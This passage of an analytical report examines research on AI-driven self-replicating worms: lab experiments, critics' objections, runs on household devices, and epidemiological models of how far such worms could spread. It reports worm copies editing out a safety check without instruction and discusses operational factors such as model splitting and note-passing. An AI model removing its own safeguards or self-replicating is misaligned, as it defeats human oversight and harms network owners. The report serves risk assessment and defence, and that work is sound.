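The test network also had one GPU for every seven machines, a higher share than in most offices. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them large enough to run their model, but these are concentrated in data centres and research clusters. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of the servers on the public internet have suitable GPUs.

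### What happened when the researchers lost track of it

In one run, Guan and colleagues accidentally included a file with the test network's administrator passwords in the worm's code. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one, which they had overlooked. That copy still had the passwords and infected the network again. The researchers left this run out of their results. It was a single accident, but it shows that one exposed password file can make a worm like this spread much faster, and that one missed copy can reinfect a network.

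On several other occasions, a copy edited the worm's code, without being instructed to, to remove a safety check that was preventing it from running on a new host. The check was meant to stop someone from starting the worm outside the laboratory by mistake. The worm never left the test network, because the software containing it was out of its reach. But a built-in off switch would be a poor safeguard, since a program that can rewrite itself could remove the switch.

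### The critics and the replies

Most outside experts accepted the results but doubted that they would carry over to real networks. In Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the work was valuable and probably the first of its kind, but he expected a much less frightening outcome in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called the Toronto worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment".

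Both descriptions are accurate, and Guan and colleagues do not deny them. They say they wanted to test the worm's reasoning, not its ability to find a few weak machines among many secure ones or to avoid being caught, and they argue that their basic finding holds despite these limits. That is reasonable if the finding is that such a worm can exist, but it does not help anyone estimate how many machines one would infect. In a real network, the worm would spend much of its time on machines with no weaknesses to find, and it already tended to report weaknesses that did not exist.

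The critics and the researchers disagree more about detection. Agee said that even basic monitoring could detect the worm's scanning and repeated attacks. Guan and colleagues reply that they deliberately gave the prototype no means of hiding, so its traces don't show what a criminal's version would leave. This is true of some traces, but a worm that fails in two attempts out of three leaves others just by attacking. It is unknown whether a small model could attack while leaving few traces, because nobody has published a test.

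O'Reilly also objected that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new host would be easy to notice. Air and colleagues point out that transfers of this size are routine wherever people work with AI models. This is a fairly good reply, because those are also the places that have large GPUs. They add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. This is less convincing, because the ten-day figure covers intrusions in general, and many intruders move far less than 100 GB and try to stay hidden.

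Some claims about the Toronto worm also went further than the experiment. One example is the University of Toronto's title, *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, told Live Science that a claim of this sort was "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because malicious software has always been able to threaten any device with a vulnerable program on it. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, was more alarmed and said that people could not solve the problem by patching, because the worm would find another hole each time they closed one.

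Vazdar is right about the outbreak as a whole, but patching still protects individual machines, because owners could have corrected every weakness in the experiment. David Lie, a Toronto professor whom the researchers thank for his comments on their paper, took a middle view in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. He called the work a "wake-up call" and said the same kind of AI can find weaknesses for defenders to fix.

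### How much of the size objection remains

The experiments show that a useful model can be moved between machines despite its size. Palisade's agents moved 119 GB and started the model on the receiving machine, and the best of them did this in most of their runs. The Toronto worm shows that a model small enough to spread can also be capable enough to attack other machines, at least when the targets have known flaws and nobody is watching.

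The Toronto design also weakens O'Reilly's objection, which assumes that the weights have to travel to every host. A worm that infected all 33 machines the way Palisade's agents did would have to move about 3.9 TB. The Toronto worm would have to move at most 400 GB, because only the five GPU hosts might need a copy of its model.

Watkins doubts that a model as powerful as Mythos could replicate itself, and no experiment has shown otherwise, because none has moved a frontier model's weights from one hacked machine to another.

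These worms also still depend on GPUs. The Toronto worm reduced the number of large GPUs needed, but not to zero, and every model in these experiments ran on a GPU with at least 80 GB of memory or on a company's own servers. On a home or small office network, such a worm would have to connect to a GPU it had captured elsewhere, or use a model small enough to run on the local devices, as researchers at Anthropic tried later in the year.

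## Can it run on cheap household devices?

Cheap household devices can already run language models, but nobody has demonstrated an AI worm that runs on them. A model that fits on one such device is usually too weak to plan an attack, and a better model split across many devices runs very slowly. In the main study of the question, published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices. But the only open-weight model that completed their full test was far too large to run on those devices.

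Wright (2026), in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’*, quotes the researchers, who expect homes and small businesses to be early targets because their devices are numerous, online, historically poorly secured and increasingly equipped with small AI chips. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the study, mentions the Kimwolf malware, which at its peak had infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap Android TV boxes and routers.

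To spread among such devices, an AI worm has to find another device, gain the ability to run programs on it, get a model working there and start the next round of copying. Zhou and Freeman tested parts of this process in separate experiments, but no experiment covered the whole process on real household devices.

| Experiment | Who or what set up the model | Devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a model | The researchers | 15 real Android TV boxes | Gemma 4 26B ran at 0.39 tokens per second |
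| Installing a model | Qwen3.5-9B | 9 types of hardware | Llama 3.1 8B ran on 8 of them |
| Spreading through a network | GLM-5.2 | 8 emulated Android devices | Llama 3.1 8B ran on all 8 in 4 of 5 trials |
| Passing on notes | Qwen3.5-9B | Unfamiliar household devices | Success rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% |

### Splitting a model across TV boxes

The TV boxes were off-brand and cost about $55 each. Each had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold Gemma 4 26B, which takes up 13 GB even at 4 bits per weight, so the researchers split the model across the boxes.

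This is possible because a language model is a stack of layers, each of which processes a token and passes the result to the next. According to 量子位, each box held two layers, for a total of 30. At 4 bits per weight, two layers take up less than 1 GB and leave most of the box's memory for Android. At 16 bits they would need about 3.5 GB, which is probably too much. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), which quotes a report in Ars Technica, says the researchers used quantisation as well as splitting.

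Splitting the model across fifteen boxes provides enough memory but doesn't make it faster. Each box has to wait for the previous one to finish with a token, and the first box can't start on the next token until the fifteenth has finished, because the model needs each token to work out the one after it. At any moment, one box is working and fourteen are waiting. The fifteen boxes therefore write text more slowly than a single box with enough memory would, because they also spend time sending results over the network.

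At 0.39 tokens per second, a 500-token instruction would take 21 minutes, and 100,000 tokens would take about three days. At 500 tokens per step, those 100,000 tokens would cover only 200 steps, and the Toronto worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each host. The boxes would also need time to process the output of every command. Findley's 2013 server generated tokens 13 times as fast and was still slow enough to frustrate most people.

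An attacker could raise the boxes' total output by running several agents at once, since the first box can start on one agent's token while the second works on another's. Each agent would still wait at least 2.6 seconds for every token.

According to 量子位, the researchers estimate that Kimwolf's two million devices, split into groups of 15, could run some 133,000 copies of the model and together generate 80,000 tokens per second, about as many as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. At 0.39 tokens per second for each group, the total would be only 52,000, so the higher figure seems to be based on faster boxes or more than one agent per group. Both totals also depend on every device having as much memory as a TV box, and many cheap routers have far less.

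Even the higher total is small for two million devices. An attacker could rent 40 GPUs at $2 an hour each for about $1,900 a day. Stolen TV boxes are therefore a poor source of computing power, and their main attraction is that no cloud company can switch them off.

The experiment also left out the hardest parts of running a model on stolen devices. The researchers owned the boxes, connected them to one local network and, according to 量子位, split and installed the model themselves. Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so a worm would usually have to group devices from different homes. If each connection took 20 milliseconds, this would add only 0.3 seconds to the 2.6 seconds per token. The bigger problem would be keeping every box available. If each were on and reachable 95% of the time, all 15 would be available at once only 46% of the time. Spare copies of each piece of the model would help, but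 would require more boxes.

### What fits on a single device

The alternative is a model small enough for one device. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried this on a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory, the same amount as one of the TV boxes. He used Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has a billion parameters and was a 768 MB file at 4 bits. It generated about 13 tokens per second, 33 times as fast as the fifteen boxes, and read its input at about 37 tokens per second. The board kept running part of his house during the test. It warmed from 54 to 68 degrees, but the heat did not force it to slow down.

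The model did less well at following instructions. Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for any others. When he asked it to switch on a garage light that was not on the list, it wrote a command to do so. It also wrapped some commands in formatting that he had told it to leave out. It passed six of his eight checks. The next model up, with 4 billion parameters, needed about 3.6 GB of memory, but the board had only 3 GB to spare.

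Six prompts on one evening are a weak test, but they show that an attacker using a 4 GB device must choose between running a poor model at a useful speed and running a small part of a much better one. Saxton's conclusion that computing is "no longer the hard part" is true for switching lights on and off. It is less convincing for an AI worm, because nobody has shown that a model with a billion parameters can plan an attack, and the models that come closest don't fit on his board.

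### Getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware

In the second experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested whether a small model could install another model on unfamiliar hardware. Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm had often failed at this step. It is harder on household devices than on servers because household devices have many different processors and operating systems. A program that works on one device may need different supporting software on another, or may not run there at all.

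The agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model small enough to run on many laptops, and got a working model onto eight of the nine types of hardware. This is perhaps the study's most impressive result, but the nine types were not all cheap household devices. According to 量子位, they included a Mac, a PC with an RTX 4090, and the Jetson Nano, a small board for robotics and similar projects. The agent installed Llama 3.1 8B, an older, well-known and widely documented model from Meta, rather than a copy of itself.

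### Notes for the next copy

The researchers also tested whether agents could learn from the failures of earlier ones. When an agent using Qwen3.5-9B got stuck, the harness started a new agent and gave it the first agent's notes, error messages and list of attempted solutions. The first generation succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time. Over the next five generations the rate was between 61% and 84%, although the model's weights had not changed.

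An improvement this large would help a worm a great deal. If it had one chance on each of seven devices, it would succeed on all of them 0.4% of the time at the first rate and 30% of the time at the highest. Copies could also exchange notes easily, because notes are tiny compared with a model. Many household devices are identical, so once one copy had worked out how to run a model on a particular TV box, every later copy could follow the same instructions. An ordinary script might then work just as well, and the worm would need its model mainly for devices that no copy had encountered before.

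量子位 compares this to Lamarckian evolution, the theory that living things pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The comparison is reasonable, but the harness selected what to pass on and delivered it reliably. A worm in the wild would have to get its notes from a device where it had failed to one it had not yet tried, and it might spread a wrong diagnosis as easily as a right one.

Help from a stronger model was much less useful. Zhou and Freeman let Qwen3.5-9B consult Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable closed model, but its results did not improve. According to 量子位, the small model could not make enough sense of complicated faults to ask useful questions. This makes it less attractive for a worm to run a small model on the device for routine work and consult a commercial model when it gets stuck. Opus might have helped more if it could have inspected the device itself, but a worm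 that used it this way would depend on Anthropic failing to detect it.

### The network of eight devices

The third experiment came closest to a real worm. The researchers set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and planted the worm on one of them. It had to find the others, copy its files to them, install a working model on each and start a new copy of itself there. Using GLM-5.2, it reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. If these totals include the first device, as they seem to, it completed 34 of 35 possible infections.

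That is a much better record than Palisade's agents or the Toronto worm achieved, but this worm did not have to break into the devices, because the researchers had left a connection for controlling them open without a login. Because there were only five trials, the true rate of reaching all eight devices could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

Nolan reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete every step. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could not yet combine the steps reliably, but the researchers expect small models to gain this ability.

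GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters (Ganglani, 2026, *GLM 5.2 (744B) MIT Open Model After Claude Ban*). At 4 bits per weight, it would take up 372 GB of memory. The fifteen TV boxes have 60 GB in total, or 4 GB each, so the model would fill 93 of them and leave no room for Android. In a data centre, it would need five 80 GB GPUs.

The model that spread was therefore Llama 3.1 8B, as in the installation test, while GLM-5.2 made the decisions, presumably on larger computers outside the network of eight. The new copies could hardly have used Llama to make decisions, since it is older and much smaller than some of the models that failed. In a real outbreak, such a worm would stop spreading as soon as somebody cut off its access to GLM-5.2. Palisade's tests with Claude Opus 4.6 had the same limitation.

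Even Llama 3.1 8B would be a tight fit on the TV boxes. At 4 bits, its weights alone need about 4 GB, which is all the memory one box has. The worm could handle Android's software on the emulated devices, but those ran on Google's cloud computers, so the test did not establish whether it would fit on a $55 device.

### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026. They measured how quickly small open-weight models had improved and extrapolated that trend to GLM-5.2's level.

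GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so the forecast implies that small models will match a model roughly 25 times their size within about six and a half months. Under the densing law of Xiao and colleagues, the size needed for a given level of performance halves every 3.3 months, so a 25-fold reduction would take about 15 months, until autumn 2027. Epoch AI found that models that run on a gaming GPU lag the best models by 6 to 12 months, while open-weight models of any size lag by about four. If GLM-5.2 was among the best open-weight models when it came out, small models should catch up with it two to eight months later, between August 2026 and February 2027.

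The end of 2026 is within that second range, so the forecast is plausible. But both calculations rely mostly on benchmarks with short questions, and this task is long, so 2027 seems a safer guess.

Some evidence suggests that the forecast is too cautious in one respect. In Palisade Research's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the 30-billion limit, broke into another machine and copied itself there in a third of its attempts. Unlike GLM-5.2, it installed its own weights. But each attempt involved only one new machine, which had the kind of data-centre GPU the model was already using. At that success rate, a worm would also rarely get through seven devices in a row unless it could keep retrying. Small models can therefore replicate in some settings today, but the forecast is about whether they can do it reliably on unfamiliar and much weaker hardware.

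As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published results for a newer small model on the same test. Botmonster Tech's *GLM-5.4 codes like a giant model, but you can't download it* (2026) explains that GLM-5.4, the successor to GLM-5.2, runs 28 of its layers twice for every token. Its developer, Z.ai, says this makes it as good at programming as models three to four times its size. The technique could be useful to a worm because it improves a model without taking up more memory, but on TV boxes the extra passes would make a slow model slower. GLM-5.4 does not settle the question, because it is not a small model and Z.ai has not yet released its weights, which it wants to make safer first.

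If a 30-billion-parameter model matched GLM-5.2, that would show that a model of this size can direct the spread of an 8-billion-parameter model among open devices, but not that it could keep spreading on TV boxes without outside help. For that, it would have to install copies of itself. At 4 bits it takes up about 15 GB, so to make one new copy the worm would have to take over several boxes, divide the model between them and get them working together. The researchers did this by hand in the first experiment, and the worm in the third did not attempt it.

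Speed also depends on how many parameters a model uses for each token. Gemma 4 26B reached 0.39 tokens per second partly because it uses only 3.8 billion. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself in Palisade's tests, is dense, so it uses all 27 billion. If speed falls in proportion, the same boxes running Qwen would need about three weeks to write 100,000 tokens. The best candidate would be a mixture-of-experts model that planned as well as GLM-5.2 and ran as fast as Gemma, but it would still be slow. The researchers expect the number of infected devices to take days to double.

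### Was the test too easy?

Within a day, the study was criticized by Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate its headline claim. He objected that the researchers' own testing software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread, and that the target machines had no login.

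The missing login is a serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. Wright reports that they call the exploit phase of their test "trivial" and its results "an upper bound on real-world success". In another experiment, the worm had to cross a gateway between two networks of eight machines, but the researchers broke in and set up the model on the worm's behalf. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentioned the missing security steps in its first reports.

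An upper bound can be far above the true figure. If a worm that reached every open device could break into only one in ten ordinary devices, it would spread through a very different network from the one in the test. But Kimwolf infected two million devices without a language model, so malware can plainly get into many of them. The researchers had some reason to concentrate on what happens after a break-in, since others had already tested whether models can break into computers. Their result helps judge that later stage, but it is almost no evidence of how many homes a worm could enter.

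Kurtzer's point about the instructions matters only if the worry is a model that replicates on its own initiative, because a criminal would give the same instructions. Like Palisade's study, this one tested whether a model can replicate, not whether it would do so unprompted.

His objection to the testing software is harder to assess. Every AI worm needs a harness, but if this harness started each new copy whenever a device passed its checks, the model did less of the replication itself than the phrase "end to end replication" suggests. A criminal could program this step, as with the copying routines in the Toronto worm, but more of the worm's success would then depend on the programmer rather than the model.

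Marco Figueroa, a security researcher who leads Mozilla's programme of rewards for finding software flaws, was harsher. He called the study "marketing dressed up as a breakthrough", driven by fear-mongering. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that freely available ones are dangerous. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the experiments, but it does not make the measurements wrong. The researchers also say, in a sentence Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

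Kurtzer is right about the headline, though. The study's title says that AI models "may be capable" of replicating without a data centre, but the only open-weight model that completed the chain needs data-centre hardware. The researchers' advice to prepare for a world in which such replicators are "here to stay" also goes well beyond their evidence. In the test closest to a real outbreak, the worm had seven emulated devices left to infect, and none had an owner who might restart, update or unplug it.

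## How fast and how far could it spread?

An AI worm would probably take days or weeks to spread as far as the fastest past worms did in minutes, because a language model has to work through each attack and only some infected machines can run it. How far it could spread is harder to estimate, since that depends on how quickly people clean infected machines and how many suitable machines an attacker can reach. There seems to be no published count of those machines. Earlier worms give a sense of scale, and a simple epidemiological model shows which quantities matter most.

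### Four measured worms

The doubling time in this table is how long the number of infected hosts takes to double early in an outbreak, while vulnerable machines are still plentiful.

| Worm | Hosts infected | Early doubling time | What stopped the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | About 359,000 | 23 to 37 minutes | A date written into its own code |
| Slammer (2003) | About 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | Clogged networks, then a shortage of vulnerable machines |
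| Mirai (2016) | About 600,000 at its peak | About 75 minutes | No single cause, and variants still circulate |
| WannaCry (2017) | Hundreds of thousands | Not well measured | An accidental off switch |

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* gives its infection rate as 1.8 new infections per host per hour, which implies a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore and colleagues, who measured Slammer, put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes. The outbreak paused because every copy was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of the month and flood the White House's website with traffic instead.

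Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software six months after a patch became available. *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases* uses it as an example of the S-shaped curve that epidemics follow, in which growth is fast at first and then levels off. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected host would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. Slammer took longer because its own traffic congested the networks. *Darknet-Based Inference of Internet Worm Temporal Characteristics* (2010) reports that after about three minutes the infected machines were contacting more than 55 million addresses per second, and that within ten minutes Slammer had reached over 90% of vulnerable machines.

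Mirai is the closest precedent for a worm on household devices. It got into cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 common factory passwords, and it infected about 65,000 devices within 20 hours. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be reinfected within minutes if the owner left the password unchanged. Mirai's creators later published its code, and other criminals built versions that competed for the same devices.

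The WannaCry worm checked whether a certain web address existed and continued only if it did not. A researcher studying the worm registered the address without knowing that this would stop it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) says this halted the attack after seven hours. It estimates that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

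Code Red and WannaCry therefore stopped largely because of something in their own code. An AI worm might remove such code, since copies of the Toronto worm edited out a safety check that was in their way. On the other hand, Halstead and Righetti note that better security has made it much harder for individual hackers to release worms that infect thousands to tens of millions of systems, as they regularly did between 1998 and 2005.

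### The standard model

The usual way to describe a worm's growth is the equation for a disease from which people can recover and then catch it again:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − cI

The left side is the rate at which the number of infected hosts, I, changes. N is the total number of vulnerable hosts, including those already infected. The infection rate b is the number of hosts that one infected host would infect per day if all the others were still clean. The factor (1 − I/N) is the share of vulnerable hosts that are still clean, so new infections slow down as the worm runs out of targets. The removal rate c is the fraction of infected hosts that people clean or switch off each day, so the average infection lasts 1/c days.

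*Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) uses a version without removals and shows what determines b when a worm contacts addresses at random:

b = addresses tried per day × share of addresses that lead to a vulnerable machine

The 75,000 machines that Slammer infected were scattered among about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses, or one in every 57,000. For the number of infected machines to double every 8.5 seconds, each one had to try about 4,700 addresses a second. That was possible because the worm fitted into a single packet and did the same thing every time. No language model could examine machines that fast, but the harness of an AI worm could search with ordinary software and run the model only when it found a machine worth attacking.

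Early in an outbreak, almost every vulnerable machine is still clean, so the number of infected hosts grows at the rate b − c. The outbreak grows if b is greater than c and dies out if b is smaller. The ratio b/c is the average number of machines that each host infects before somebody cleans it, which epidemiologists call the basic reproduction number. Because cleaning continues, a growing outbreak levels off before every vulnerable host is infected, at N(1 − c/b) infected hosts.

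Suppose the number of machines infected by an AI worm would double every three days if nobody removed it. Then b is 0.231 per day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3). The table shows how much the worm's spread depends on removal. The third column assumes there are far more than a million vulnerable machines, so the worm doesn't run short of them.

| Average time until a host is cleaned | Doubling time | Time from one host to a million | Share of vulnerable hosts infected in the end |
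|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 days | 60 days | All |
| 10 days | 5.3 days | 105 days | 57% |
| 5 days | 22 days | 445 days | 13% |
| 4.3 days or less | No growth | Never | None |

Cleaning each infected machine after four days instead of ten would limit a worldwide outbreak to a handful of infections. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would be too slow to stop this worm. Many household devices would stay infected longer, since the owner of an infected TV box may not notice anything for years.

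The three-day doubling time is only an illustration, though it fits Zhou and Freeman's forecast for household devices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that each copy would probably take a day or more. If no copies were removed, one host would become a million in 20 days if the number doubled daily and in 140 days if it doubled weekly.

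Slow growth gives defenders time. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* estimates that a well-designed worm needs a time of (ln N)/b to reach a large share of its potential hosts, where N is the number of those hosts and b is the worm's growth rate. For Code Red, with about 360,000 vulnerable machines, this was about seven hours, and patches that arrived later would have been nearly useless. An AI worm with the same number of potential hosts and a growth rate of 0.231 per day would need about 55 days. In that time a software company could write a patch and many of its customers could install it, if somebody had noticed the worm and worked out how it was getting in.

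The equation leaves out patching and firewalls. It treats a cleaned machine as vulnerable again, which is right for a restarted camera that still has its factory password but wrong for a patched server. Patching reduces N as well as I. The equation also assumes that every host can reach every other, but firewalls divide real networks. *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases* points out that a worm can spread very quickly inside a local network once it gets past the firewall. A worm could therefore spread through one company in days but take months to get into the next.

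An outbreak can also die out by chance while few hosts are infected. In this kind of model, the probability of this is c/b for an outbreak that starts from one host, which is 43% in the ten-day example. An attacker who started with ten hosts would reduce it to about one in 4,000.

### Thinking takes computing power

Attacking another machine costs an ordinary worm almost no computing. An AI worm has to run its model for every new attack, so its growth also depends on how many tokens its hosts can process. Suppose that a GPU handles 1,000 tokens a second in total and that an attempt on one machine takes a million tokens. The GPU can then support about 86 attempts a day:

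1,000 × 86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000,000 = 86

A million tokens is a plausible order of magnitude, because the Toronto worm called its model hundreds of times per host and each call might involve a few thousand tokens. But published results suggest fewer than 86 attempts a day. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a machine making one attempt after another would make 24 to 48 a day. The Toronto worm's rate was much lower, with 996 break-in attempts in fifteen week-long runs that shared 30 GPUs, or fewer than five per GPU per day. Some of those GPUs may have been idle while the worm had few copies, so it may have been capable of a higher rate.

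If only some of the infected hosts have GPUs, those machines have to do the thinking for all the rest. The infection rate is then limited to:

b = share of infected hosts with a usable GPU × attempts per GPU per day × success rate

In the Toronto experiment, about 30% of attempts produced a working copy. The next table shows the doubling time at that success rate, before any removals.

| Share of infected hosts with a usable GPU | 5 attempts per GPU per day | 86 attempts per GPU per day |
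|---|---|---|
| 15%, as in the Toronto network | 3 days | 4 hours |
| 1% | 46 days | 2.7 days |
| 0.1% | More than a year | 27 days |

How fast the worm spreads depends heavily on the number of GPUs. On a network like Toronto's, it would double in about three days even at the low rate of attempts. If one infected machine in a hundred had a GPU, the same worm would take 46 days to double, and it would die out unless its hosts stayed infected for more than two months on average. A real worm would probably also succeed less than 30% of the time, which would lengthen every figure in the table. To keep growing, it would have to look for GPUs specifically and use other machines mainly to reach them.

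Sending the weights usually limits the spread less than running the model does. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second could send a 13 GB model 16 times a day, and hosts without a GPU need only the harness. For a worm with a fairly small model, working out how to break into each machine would often slow the spread more than sending the file would.

The limit is most severe on household devices. A network the size of Kimwolf, with the computing power of about 40 H100s, could support about 3,400 attempts a day at 86 per GPU. If 30% succeeded, the network would gain about 1,000 devices a day, and each device would have to stay infected for more than five years to cause one new infection. Even if the GPUs were twice as fast, each device would have to stay infected for over two and a half years.

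This looks inconsistent with Zhou and Freeman's doubling time of days, but both can be right if a copy takes far fewer than a million tokens. Fifteen TV boxes running at the speed Zhou and Freeman measured would generate about 34,000 tokens a day. That could be enough if the worm's copies shared ordinary scripts for identical devices and used the model only for unfamiliar ones. The worm would then spread across the familiar devices about as fast as a conventional worm, but a single fix could block the script on all of them.

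### Palisade's simulator

Palisade Research published a simulator that uses the replication times and success rates from its experiments to estimate how AI malware would spread among computers without defenses. The simulator assumes that every copy attacks in turn and that targets never run out. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in one scenario Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 53 minutes.

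The result is easy to reproduce approximately. If every copy attacks a new machine every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 each round. After sixteen rounds, or twelve hours, this gives about 13,000. The calculation is correct, but small changes in the assumptions have a huge effect on the outcome:

| Assumption | Copies after twelve hours |
|---|---|
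| 81% success, 45 minutes per attempt | About 13,000 |
| 81% success, 90 minutes per attempt | About 115 |
| 19% success, 45 minutes per attempt | About 16 |
| 8% success, 45 minutes per attempt | 3 or 4 |

The third row is probably the fairest estimate for the software Palisade tested, because the new machines ran Qwen3.5-122B rather than Opus. To keep up the rate in the first row, every copy would need access to Opus, which its provider could cut off, or an open-weight model would have to become as good as Opus at this task. An open-weight model may reach that level soon, but nobody could have started the simulated chain of infections with the models in the experiment. The last row shows how an Opus-level worm would spread if only one machine in ten were suitable.

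The assumption of unlimited targets matters even more over a longer period. If the growth in the first row continued for another twelve hours, there would be about 170 million copies, more than eight times Guan and colleagues' highest estimate of the data-centre GPUs shipped in four years. Real growth would slow long before that, as the factor (1 − I/N) in the standard model implies.

According to The Decoder, Palisade's researchers stress that the figure is an upper limit, because the targets in their tests were easy. The simulator is useful mainly as a warning about what happens if success rates rise and suitable machines become common. It doesn't show how many suitable machines there are today.

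### How many suitable hosts are there?

Air and colleagues don't estimate how many internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, but a rough range is possible. Guan and colleagues estimate that there are 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs. If these are installed eight to a server, which is common for the largest models of GPU, there are about two million servers. Most belong to large companies that protect them well. If 1% were both reachable and vulnerable, a worm could infect about 20,000 servers. At 0.1% the number would be 2,000, and at 5% it would be 100,000. These percentages are guesses, and the true figure could be outside the range.

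A pool of 20,000 servers is small compared with the number of machines Code Red infected, but it would be large enough for an outbreak. In 2004, the Witty worm infected about 12,000 computers in half an hour, although it could attack only machines that ran one company's security products. GPU servers could also support many weaker hosts. With eight GPUs per server, the pool would have 160,000 GPUs, which could sustain a worm on about a million machines in total at the Toronto network's ratio of one GPU to about seven machines.

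Home computers with large gaming GPUs would add to this, probably by a lot, but they are harder to reach than servers. A home router normally blocks connections that nobody inside the home requested, so the worm would have to get in through another device on the same network or trick somebody into letting it in. Many of these computers are also switched off for much of the day.

The best evidence of how many household devices malware could infect is how many it already has. Kimwolf infected two million, so criminals could reach at least that many in 2026. The problem is an old one, as the earlier Mirai network peaked at 600,000. Most such networks are much smaller. Stanciuc mentions one linked to the Chinese state that had taken over 1,500 routers and other devices. In total, probably several million devices are vulnerable, and there may be tens of millions, but far fewer could hold a useful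 part of a language model because many routers and cameras have very little memory.

A GPU server would be much more valuable to an AI worm than a smart device. If Kimwolf's whole network is equivalent to 40 H100s, as estimated, a single H100 has as much computing power as about 50,000 of the network's devices. A worm would therefore gain more computing power from one well-equipped GPU server than from all the smart devices in a fair-sized town.

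### Could a slow worm get further than a fast one?

Malware that spreads fast does not necessarily spread far. Slammer was extremely fast, but it ran out of targets at about 75,000 machines because it could exploit only one flaw. Ramnit, which spread among Windows PCs partly by copying itself to USB sticks, infected about 800,000 machines in the last four months of 2011. At its peak in 2015 it had an estimated 3.2 million, more than 40 times as many as Slammer. Police and security companies took down Ramnit's network that year, but new infections appeared about nine months later.

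An AI worm might combine Ramnit's persistence with more ways of infecting machines. A fixed worm can carry several methods of attack, as Nimda did in 2001 when it spread through email, shared folders and websites. But a worm that can devise new methods has a larger N, because it can infect machines that share no flaw. Like the Toronto worm, it can also return to machines it failed to infect earlier.

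The standard model partly supports this argument. An outbreak can happen despite a low success rate if each host infects more than one other machine before somebody cleans it. In one version of Palisade's experiment, each agent had to launch the next copy without help from the test software. Air and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, a host that made an attempt every 45 minutes would succeed about once every twelve hours. If it stayed infected for ten days and never ran out of equally easy targets, it would infect about 20 other machines.

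Suppose a million machines are vulnerable to an AI worm with the three-day doubling time from the earlier example. If owners take ten days on average to clean a machine, the worm levels off at about 570,000 hosts, far more than Slammer's 75,000, though it takes about four months to get there. If they take five days, it levels off at about 134,000. Below about 4.7 days, it reaches fewer machines than Slammer did, and at 4.3 days it cannot spread at all. The slow worm could therefore spread further than Slammer only if removal stayed slow for months. That seems unlikely in a company that has already discovered the worm, where removal would not have to become much faster to end the outbreak.

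A fast worm can do its damage before anyone has time to react, so even a very high removal rate the next day makes little difference. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to such worms is the need for what they call elite exploits, which work without any action by the user, give the attacker extensive control and affect widely used software. If AI helped people find more of these exploits, people could write a conventional worm that spread both fast and far, and it would not need to carry a model.

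An attacker could also combine the two approaches. *Darknet-Based Inference of Internet Worm Temporal Characteristics* describes a worm whose first hosts search for targets slowly and whose later ones search quickly, which makes it harder to trace the outbreak to its source. An AI worm could similarly spend weeks looking for flaws in a few networks and then distribute a fast script that exploits them. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only if many other machines had the same flaws.

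An AI worm that only spreads slowly has its best chance on machines that nobody cleans for months, such as household devices and forgotten servers. These are mostly the machines with the least computing power. GPU servers would let the worm grow faster, but their owners are more likely to notice it.

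## What do attackers do now, and would they gain by carrying a model?

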